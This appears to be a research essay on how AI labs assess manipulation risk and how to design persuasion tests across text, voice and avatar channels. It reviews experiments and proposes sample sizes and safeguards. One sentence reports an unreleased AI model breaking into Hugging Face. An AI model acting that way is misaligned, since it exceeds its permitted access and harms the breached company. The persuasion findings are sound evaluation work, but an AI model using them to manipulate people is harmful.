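In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing the most severe risks. Under the revised policy, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that speeds up AI research. Each tracked risk must meet five criteria. Among other things, it must be measurable and capable of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet the criteria. It said it would instead prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigate misuse.

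Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the change came after OpenAI's recent models had reached medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI also abolished the low and medium levels, so neither of GPT-4o's persuasion ratings is available under the current policy. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

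Adding a talking avatar to a model would not lead to a persuasion test under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI applies the policy again when a "significant new feature" makes its earlier safety reports on a model out of date, and an avatar might count as such a feature. But the reports cover only the tracked risks, which do not include persuasion.

Manipulation returned in May 2026, when OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. It publicly summarizes OpenAI's safety rules under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's document covers all four. The document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion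 of damage from one incident.

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release deals with many manipulation risks better than testing before release. OpenAI (2026) also says that the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, remains the foundation of its approach.

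A reasonable argument for monitoring is that the harm from an influence operation depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, and a laboratory test measures neither. Monitoring is good at finding suspicious accounts, but a more persuasive voice would also affect users whose accounts look normal. For GPT-4o's speech, OpenAI's moderation software checked a written transcript of the conversation. If monitoring still works that way, it could catch a false claim but not a tone of voice that made people more willing to believe it.

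In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was again changing its rules by rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two cybersecurity developments prompted the decision, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). They were the hacking ability of a forthcoming model, Astra, and an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

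OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reflects the same priorities. It opens with the seven points OpenAI considers most important about the safety of the launch. These include hacking, resistance to misuse and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, but not persuasion through any channel.

### What Google DeepMind and the UK government look for

By contrast, Google DeepMind's written policy places manipulation among the most severe risks. In September 2025, the company announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of the policy, from April 2026, still lists manipulation as a form of misuse alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

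The definition, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. It doesn't specify a channel, so a model that reached this level only when speaking would still qualify, and a test in text alone could miss the danger. The definition includes behaviour as well as belief, which matters because attitude change predicted action poorly in the petition experiments.

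A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants. Its researchers then discussed the open problems in this kind of testing in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, worked on Hackenburg and colleagues' large experiments with typed conversation. The results can guide policy on AI in general only if the differences between models and between strategies are similar in other channels.

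That assumption is safer when comparing models than when comparing strategies. A model that argues well in writing will probably also argue well aloud, since it can use the same words. But a strategy that relies on many facts may lose more of its persuasiveness in speech than one built on stories.

### Typed chatbots against campaign videos

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked whether AI is now more persuasive than ordinary political advertising. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

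In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. Others had a typed conversation with an AI that argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The experiment measured whether people supported the policy at all, so the effects below are changes in the share of supporters. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues instead measured shifts in average agreement.

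The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, significantly more than the video advertisement's 13.5 (p < 0.001). Each of the four models raised support more than the video did, with gains ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The experiment was also supposed to include a video advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced it with a blank page. Chen and colleagues moved those participants into the control group and used an estimate of the video's effect from one of their earlier studies. That estimate was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they reweighted it to match the new participants, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots were more persuasive either way, but the reweighting nearly doubles their lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7, so the size of their advantage on this issue is uncertain.

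The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had no human video because Chen and colleagues reasoned that the older models had already overtaken the advertisements. In their earlier study, which used Claude 3.5, AI and human persuasion had not differed significantly. The benchmark is most useful for tracking such changes, because it repeats much the same comparison as models improve. Both experiments took place in 2025, so they do not cover models released since.

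### Why the benchmark is not a test of channel

Someone who looked only at the channels might conclude that text is more persuasive than video. Wittenberg and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction when they gave people the same words in both forms. The results do not conflict, because the chatbots differed from the advertisement in several other ways:

- **Interactivity.** People could question the chatbot, but could only watch the video.
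- **Length.** In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words. At 150 words a minute, the video had room for about 75 to 150.
- **Source.** One persuader was an AI and the other a human advocate.
- **Content.** The chatbot chose its own arguments and could adapt them to each person.

Interactivity could account for most of the gap. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation had an effect 41% to 52% larger than a fixed message by the same model. Adding that to the advertisement's 13.5 points gives

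13.5 × 1.41 ≈ 19.0 and 13.5 × 1.52 ≈ 20.5

The chatbots' actual effect was 20.3. This is only a rough check, because the studies used different scales and the gain from conversation may come from the extra information. But it shows that the result can be explained without an effect of channel.

Changing the medium, wording, length and style together is reasonable for a comparison with real campaigns, because a campaign chooses between buying an advertisement and running a chatbot, each with its usual length and style, rather than between text and video with the same words. The benchmark rests on the assumption that an AI campaign would use typed chat, which was a fair guess in 2025 but is less certain now that companies sell AI agents that can hold a phone conversation.

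The instructions given to the AI also made a large difference. For each participant, Chen and colleagues randomly chose either a simple request to persuade or the fact-based instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, so every model ran with both. Overall, the fact-based instruction gave no advantage. It lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, while Claude and Grok did slightly better with it. For GPT-5, the estimated difference between instructions was larger than the chatbots' lead over the immigration video, though it is imprecise. A developer who tested GPT-5 with only the fact-based instruction could badly underestimate how persuasive it is.

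Chen and colleagues' results also weaken the case that facts make AI persuasive. The team had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, on a scale from 1 to 5. Conversations with more evidence and named sources did not change attitudes more. Attitude change was most strongly associated with urging people to act, such as by calling their state representative. Each extra point on that rating went with a further shift of 0.38 points on a five-point attitude scale. But an AI may well suggest a phone call because the person already sounds convinced, so the call to action could result from persuasion rather than cause it. The comparison with Hackenburg and colleagues is also limited, because they counted individual claims, while these ratings measured how prominent evidence was.

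### The practical case for text

Large experiments are easier to run in text because participants need only a browser. A spoken conversation also requires a microphone, a quiet room and a willingness to talk aloud to a machine, and the people who meet those conditions may not be typical. Chen and colleagues recruited more than 19,000 people, whereas the audio group in Moore and colleagues' study of GPT-5 had 24. OpenAI and the Brigham Young researchers have run large voice tests, but these remain unusual.

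Tests in text are also less likely to go wrong. Chen and colleagues lost half of their video comparison because of the blank page, and the avatar in *Future You* also had technical faults. OpenAI found that synthetic speech handled some written material, such as equations, poorly, and warned that its test recordings might not reflect the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real use. Typed conversations give researchers an exact record, which they can search for false claims without first correcting a transcript.

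Text also makes it easier to compare different companies' models. All the leading models can write, but a voice test has to use either each company's own voice or one voice for every model. If each model uses its company's voice, one might score higher because it sounds pleasant. Using a shared voice removes that problem, but then the test no longer covers the product that people use.

These are good reasons to use text for comparing models, provided that a voice or face makes them all more persuasive by a similar amount. They are weaker reasons when a developer must decide whether a model exceeds a fixed limit. OpenAI placed GPT-4o's text at the boundary between low and medium risk, where a small channel effect could have changed the rating. Wittenberg and colleagues' political advertisements had about twice the effect as video that they had as text, so only the video would exceed a limit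 set between the two effects.

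## How should a persuasion test be designed if the channel may matter?

A developer that wants to know how persuasive its product is should test text, voice and avatar separately, with each working as it would for real users. Finding out why they differ requires a second experiment that keeps the arguments the same and changes only the delivery. Nobody has published a full version of this second experiment with a conversational AI, so the designs, sample sizes and carry-over rule below are proposals, though they borrow parts from existing studies.

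### Two questions, two designs

Hamada and Gu distinguish the total effect of an avatar from its direct effect. Their software adds an avatar to a commercial voice AI without changing the rest of the service. The conversation can still change, because people who see a face may say different things and get different replies. The total effect includes those changes. To estimate the direct effect, an experimenter has to fix the content in advance, for example by playing everyone the same recording.

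A test of a deployed system should measure the channel's total effect. If a voice gets people talking about their families and this makes them easier to persuade, that is part of the product's influence. Each channel should keep its natural length, pace and style, and use the instructions that work best for it. In UK experiments with typed conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. A developer that tested voice with instructions written for text could greatly underestimate how persuasive the voice can be.

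Researchers can avoid this by trying several sets of instructions for each channel in a pilot, then measuring the best set for each on new participants. New participants are necessary because the best set's lead in the pilot is usually partly luck.

Statistical adjustment cannot turn a test of the total effect into a test of the direct effect. Hamada and Gu warn against adjusting for anything that happens after the avatar appears, such as how interesting the conversation was. Suppose an avatar interests some people who would otherwise be bored. If researchers compared only the interested people in each group, the avatar group would include people who would have been bored without it, and the other group would not, so the groups would no longer be alike. Hamada and Gu also advise researchers to record the date and version of a commercial service, since an update can change its voice and replies.

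### Crossing arguments, channel and relevance

The explanatory design starts with two groups, one that reads a message and one that hears the same words. Comparing them shows whether delivery makes a difference. Adding strong and weak versions of the message makes four groups and gives an estimate of b3, how much the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones changes between text and voice. Dividing each group by whether people have a stake in the topic makes eight. This last step is needed because the ELM predicts that a voice will have different effects at high and low relevance.

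The strong and weak versions of a message should match in length, difficulty and number of arguments. Researchers should pretest them on people from the same population, letting them read at their own pace. One pair of messages is not enough, because people differ a great deal in what convinces them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK ranked Reddit comments by how convincing they were, and some ranked first a comment that others ranked last. Using several pairs on several topics would make the result depend less on one writer's idea of a good argument.

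The 1981 exam experiment varied relevance by telling some students that a policy would start next year and others that it would start in ten years. A modern version could avoid the deception by using real proposals and randomly assigning people to hear about one for their own area or one for a distant region.

Keeping the words the same across channels is easy when the messages are fixed. For conversations, *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched the facts instead. The study used five arguments about recycling and five about public transport, each with a supporting fact, and presented them in an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. After each reply from the chatbot or game, a program checked which facts had not yet come up and added them to the next instruction. Participants could not finish until all five had appeared.

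This did not match the number of words, though. The game produced about 1,890 words per session and the chatbot about 530. Hackenburg and colleagues had a similar problem when they limited their AI to the length of human debaters' messages, because the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Their solution was to reset the requested length every day:

new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

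Here E is the intended average, M is the average so far and p is the share of the sample already collected. If the intended average is 51 words and the first 40% of the sample averages 60, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. The AI's messages finally averaged 55 words, which is close enough for many purposes. The same method could equalize the length of typed and spoken replies.

### Isolating the parts of a channel

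Speech differs from text in its pace, its sound and how easily people can go back over it. An avatar adds a face, which may be still or moving. The comparisons proposed below each change only one of these features and keep the wording the same.

| First version | Second version | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Text that appears all at once | Text released at speaking speed, which stays on screen | Pace |
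| Text released at speaking speed | Voice with a live transcript | The sound of the voice |
| Voice with a live transcript | Voice alone | Being able to reread |
| Text released at speaking speed | Silent avatar with captions | The face, without a voice |
| Voice alone | Voice with a still portrait | A picture of the speaker |
| Voice with a still portrait | Voice with a moving avatar | Facial movement |

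Hamada and Gu's software can run the last two comparisons, since it can hide the avatar, show it motionless or move its mouth in time with the sound. Participants in every group should reply in the same way, either by typing or by speaking. Otherwise the experiment would also test the effect of saying things aloud.

Even a single change can have side effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI slower and briefer, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. Text released at speaking speed might also seem more human, or just annoying. Because the researchers changed speed and length together, we can't tell which of the two reduced persuasion. They could find out by releasing the full-length replies slowly.

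*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment with an isolating arm, which separated the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of its promotion. About 22% of people chose a sponsored product from an ordinary search page, and 61% did so after a chatbot promoted it. In a third group, the chatbot only listed the sponsored products first, and 27% chose one, which was not significantly more than with the search page. Most of the increase therefore came from the active promotion, which could not have been established from the first two groups alone.

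### Why interactivity has to stay the same

A written message and a spoken conversation differ both in channel and in whether people can reply. Being able to reply could easily have the larger effect, since typed conversation was clearly more persuasive than a fixed message in the UK experiments, whereas video's advantage over text has been small.

Other studies have found no benefit from conversation, so researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a randomized trial, compared a single AI-written message with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing. Both increased people's intention to take a stool test by about 12 to 13 points compared with no message. The chatbot increased it by 1.0 point more than the message did (95% confidence interval −3.4 to 5.5).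 Intention to have a colonoscopy was 1.2 points lower with the chatbot than with the message (−4.8 to 2.4).

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, also found no difference, but their experiment was much less precise. They assigned 200 Hebrew speakers to consider five policy questions by either reading paragraphs written by a person or an AI, or chatting with a person or an AI on Telegram. People changed 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers after talking to the AI and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. Havin and Kleinman interpret the results as strong support for no difference, but judging by the width of their intervals, either format could have changed about 15 percentage points more answers than the other. Treating every answer as independent would still leave a margin of about 7 points. The experiment also had no group that answered the questions twice without reading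 or chatting in between, so people may have changed some answers because they were wavering.

Alavi and colleagues gave chatbot users and essay readers the same facts. Of the chatbot users, 79% reported that the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay readers. But there was no such difference in their intention to act, and only 43 people took part.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* compares AI persuaders with human ones, so it doesn't measure how much conversation helps an AI. If conversation helped both equally, the gap between them would not change. On its own, using fixed messages instead of conversation made almost no difference to that gap (−0.05 standard deviations, p = 0.53). Once the analysis also accounted for the AI model and the topic, the difference grew to −0.49 and became highly significant. However, that second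 analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and its authors caution that it may have fitted noise.

The safest design uses either fixed messages in every channel or conversation in every channel. Researchers who want to know whether a voice's effect depends on interactivity can vary both channel and interactivity, but this doubles the number of groups.

### What to measure

The main outcome should be attitude change, measured with the same questions before and after. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three items on a 0-to-100 scale, which is less noisy than using a single item. Moore and colleagues collected ratings at each turn and found that about half of the participants barely changed theirs, while the rest changed early and then partly reverted. Repeated questions could show whether a voice persuades people immediately, as a first impression might, or only as the arguments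 accumulate. But they may also prompt people to think, so it would be wise to ask them of only a randomly chosen subset.

To find out how people were persuaded, the experiment needs other measures as well:

- **Listed thoughts.** Participants type what went through their minds, and coders who do not know the channel count the thoughts that concern the merits of the proposal. This gives a measure of elaboration that does not depend on the advantage of strong arguments.
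- **Recall.** A short quiz checks whether listeners took in as much as readers. Alavi and colleagues included two questions on facts that nobody had seen, to discourage guessing.
- **Claims delivered.** Software can count these from transcripts. In the UK experiments, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. In speech, the count should stop where the listener interrupted.
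- **A real choice.** This could be a donation, a product or a signature. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, people counted as having signed a petition only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form.
- **A delayed follow-up.** Repeating the attitude questions after a month or more tests the ELM's prediction that attitudes formed by careful thought last longer.

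Asking people how persuasive the AI seemed is easier than most of these, but it doesn't measure how much the AI persuaded them, as the spoken conversations about feminism showed. Alavi and colleagues found a similar mismatch with learning. People who played the game rated their learning lower than essay readers did (3.3 against 4.1 out of 5), yet they scored higher on a quiz the next day (2.6 against 2.1 out of 5). The difference in quiz scores was not statistically significant, so the study does not prove that the game taught more, but someone relying on the ratings alone would have confidently concluded that the essay did.

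Ratings are especially risky for comparing channels, because a pleasant voice could improve every rating without changing any opinions. They are also a poor guide to why persuasion worked. After the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about 14 features of the conversation, such as whether it had stirred their emotions or helped them plan what to do. The AI scored higher than the professional canvassers on all 14. The researchers note that people who feel convinced may rate everything about the persuader more highly.

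### How many people does a test need?

Suppose final attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points. By the same rule of 2.8 standard errors used above for *Future You*, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two channels requires

n = 2 × (2.8 × 25 ÷ 2)² = 2,450 people per group

An interaction combines four averages instead of two, which adds to the noise. Its standard error is 25 × √(4/n), compared with 25 × √(2/n) for a simple difference, so a 2-point interaction in a two-by-two design requires

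n = 4 × (2.8 × 25 ÷ 2)² = 4,900 people per group

Testing the interaction requires 19,600 people in total, four times as many as testing the simple difference. Testing whether that interaction depends on relevance requires eight groups of 9,800 people each.

Measuring attitudes before the conversation reduces these sample sizes, because much of the variation in final attitudes already exists by then. If the before and after measures correlate at r, the required sample shrinks to (1 − r²) times its original size.

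| Effect to detect | People per group, no baseline | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-point difference between two channels | 2,450 | 1,568 | 882 |
| 4-point interaction, four groups | 1,225 | 784 | 441 |
| 2-point interaction, four groups | 4,900 | 3,136 | 1,764 |
| 2-point three-way interaction, eight groups | 9,800 | 6,272 | 3,528 |

Existing studies show that this level of precision is achievable. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as they could for their expert study, rather than calculating a sample size, and aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each type of human persuader. Their comparison of the limited AI with the coached debaters used 1,396 and 1,081 conversations, respectively. Its margin of error was about 1.65 points, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.4 points. Many people took part in several conversations, so fewer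 people had to be recruited. In a channel experiment, though, someone who has just heard the AI speak might imagine its voice while reading its text in a later conversation.

Yes-or-no choices need larger samples. If about 40% of people would sign a petition, the standard deviation is 49 percentage points, and detecting a 5-point difference between channels takes about 1,500 people per group. Follow-ups also need a larger starting sample, which has to be twice as large if half the participants don't return, as happened in the two-month follow-up of the whale experiment.

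Dropout can also bias the result. Some people will leave when asked to use a microphone, and those who stay may be more patient or more interested. To keep the groups comparable, researchers should check every participant's sound and microphone before assigning channels, even though some participants will only read.

### When can a text result stand in for voice or an avatar?

To show that two channels are about equally persuasive, researchers need an equivalence test, not just a non-significant difference. They decide in advance on a margin, the largest difference they would ignore. They run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those two limits.

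In the cancer-screening trial, the 90% interval for the chatbot's lead in colonoscopy intention runs from about −4.3 to 1.8 points. The two formats would count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the interval, because afterward they can always choose one wide enough to contain it.

If two channels are equally persuasive, a test needs about 2,680 people per group to have 80% power to show that they differ by less than 2 points. Adjusting for a baseline measure that correlates 0.8 with the outcome reduces this to about 960. If the true difference is 1 point, a test without a baseline measure needs about 7,700 people per group, because that is only 1 point from the 2-point limit.

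A developer does not always need full equivalence. When the question is whether a system exceeds a safety limit, it matters only whether voice or an avatar is more persuasive than text. The proposed rule is that a text result can stand in for another channel if all of the following are true:

1. A bridging experiment has compared the two channels directly, with the same interactivity and outcome, using a model about as persuasive as the new one.
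2. The highest plausible effect in text, plus the highest plausible advantage of the other channel, is below the limit. "Highest plausible" means the top of the 90% confidence interval.
3. This holds for weak arguments as well as strong ones, and for topics that matter to people as well as topics that do not.
4. The voice, the face and the way people interact with them have not changed substantially since the bridging experiment.

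Suppose the limit is 12 points. A new model's effect in text is 9 points, with an upper bound of 10, and the bridging experiment found that voice adds 0.5 points, with an upper bound of 1.8. The two upper bounds add up to 11.8, which is under the limit, so the text result is enough. If the limit were 11, the developer would have to test the model with voice too. Adding them is deliberately cautious, since both estimates are unlikely to be that far too low at once.

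The first condition requires a similarly persuasive model because a channel may multiply the persuasive effect rather than add a fixed amount. If voice makes any message 20% more persuasive, it adds 1 point to a 5-point effect but 3 points to a 15-point effect. The third condition matters because voice can help weak arguments while hurting strong ones, and an average across both would hide this.

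Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of an outcome like heart attacks. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) applies the theory of surrogate endpoints to experiments with AI-generated answers and examines when the effect on a stand-in recovers the effect on people. By the same standard, the size of an AI's persuasive effect in text has to predict the size of its effect by voice. Showing that the same people are easy to persuade in both channels is not enough. A bridging experiment on attitudes is also weak evidence about actions, because the two matched poorly in the petition experiments.

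Ranking models is easier than measuring how persuasive each one is, because the order doesn't change if voice adds 2 points to every model's score. To justify a ranking based on text, developers could test several models in both text and voice and check that the differences between models stay roughly the same.

### Could simulated people replace participants?

Some researchers use AI models in place of human participants, which costs far less than recruiting people. Current models are poor substitutes in studies of persuasion. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked models to make the same judgement as users of an online forum who state whether a reply changed their view. The models' agreement with those users ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

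Pohl and colleagues matched each of 391 participants with a simulated counterpart that had the same personal characteristics and starting opinion and read the same comments. Five of the six main models showed no significant overall bias in either direction. However, their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale, and the simulated participants changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. All six models failed when they were not given the participants' real starting opinions.

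The models also could not predict which comments people would find convincing. This is a serious problem for any test of the ELM, because such a test depends on knowing how people respond to strong and weak arguments. A simulation might produce a believable average shift and still get the interaction wrong.

The choice of simulator can change which AI looks most persuasive. Moore and colleagues found that the same persuaders ranked differently depending on how the simulated target was built. When an ordinary model played the target, its opinion moved towards the position of a deliberately naive persuader. A version that kept an explicit record of its beliefs moved slightly away. That version scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary model. But another AI gave those scores, so they are weaker evidence than a match with human opinion change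 would be.

Channel adds a further difficulty because a text model cannot hear a voice, so the experimenter has to describe it. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* notes that the model may miss the treatment if the instructions hide it, but may respond to the description if they reveal the design. A model told that it is hearing "a warm, trustworthy voice" will probably report what it has read about such voices. Models that process sound can be given the voice itself, but unlike people, they do not get tired, lose their place or feel awkward about interrupting.

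Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used LLMs to simulate the participants in an experiment where people had rated the accuracy of political headlines. The simulated responses supported only some of the conclusions drawn from the human responses.

Simulation has better uses than replacing people outright. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a method that combines a human sample with a larger set of AI predictions. This can make estimates more precise, depending on how biased the predictions are. The benefit might be small in a channel experiment. If predictions correlated at 0.3 with the variation that baseline attitudes left unexplained, using them as an extra baseline measure would cut the required sample by only 9%. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response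 Data* (2026) recommends calibrating a model on human data and using it only after it passes an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. Even then, the method does not cover safety-critical claims without separate human evidence, and the claim that a voice is safe to release would be safety-critical.

Simulated participants can still help find faults before a study starts, such as an AI that skips one of its assigned arguments. AI judges can count claims or sort transcripts if people check a sample of their work.

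### A smaller design

Most university researchers could not afford the full experiment, though a large AI company could. With a baseline correlation of 0.8, detecting a 2-point interaction separately at high and at low relevance takes eight groups of 1,764, or about 14,100 people. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, 20-minute sessions would cost about £56,000 in pay, before recruitment fees and the isolating arms. The UK experiments recruited more than five times as many people.

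A smaller version could keep only the four most important groups, which would receive strong or weak arguments, in text or voice, on a topic that affects them. With 441 people in each group, or 1,764 in total, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point interaction. With 882 people per channel, it would have the same chance of detecting a 2-point average difference between text and voice. Paying participants would cost about £7,000.

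The main weaknesses of this version are that it cannot show whether a voice works as a cue for people with little at stake, and that it could miss a modest interaction, because the estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points. Researchers could run it first and use the result to choose what to add. If the voice reduced the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones, the next group should get a transcript. If it helped strong and weak arguments equally, adding a low-relevance topic would be more informative.

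A developer that only needs to know how persuasive its product is can avoid the expense of varying argument quality. Two groups of 882 and a control group would be enough to compare text with voice, and the money saved could pay for an avatar group or a real choice.

### Consent and debriefing

The consent form should tell participants that they may talk to an AI and that it may argue for a position. Hackenburg and colleagues told participants in their UK experiments beforehand that they might talk to an AI, and debriefed everyone afterwards. Researchers running voice and avatar studies should also explain what happens to recordings, since a voice can identify a person. Hamada and Gu's software does not capture the participant's voice, but the company providing the voice AI may still keep the conversation.

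The UK AI Security Institute does not let its researchers share most persuasion transcripts, partly because they often contain personal information and partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

When a study uses weak arguments, researchers deliberately give some participants poor reasons to believe something. The proposed safeguard is to make every claim true in both the strong and weak versions, so that the weak one is unconvincing but not false. The AI may still invent facts in live conversations, and participants are bad at noticing. Researchers could run an automated fact-check and send each participant corrections straight away, even if they plan a follow-up. Measuring more cleanly how long persuasion lasts does not justify leaving people misinformed for a month. Everyone should get the debriefing in writing, including those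 who only heard the AI, so that they can reread it.

Participants should be able to reverse real choices where possible. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants learned which products were sponsored and could then revise their decision to keep the product or take cash. Researchers running petition studies could likewise offer to help people withdraw their signatures and unsubscribe from the organization's emails.
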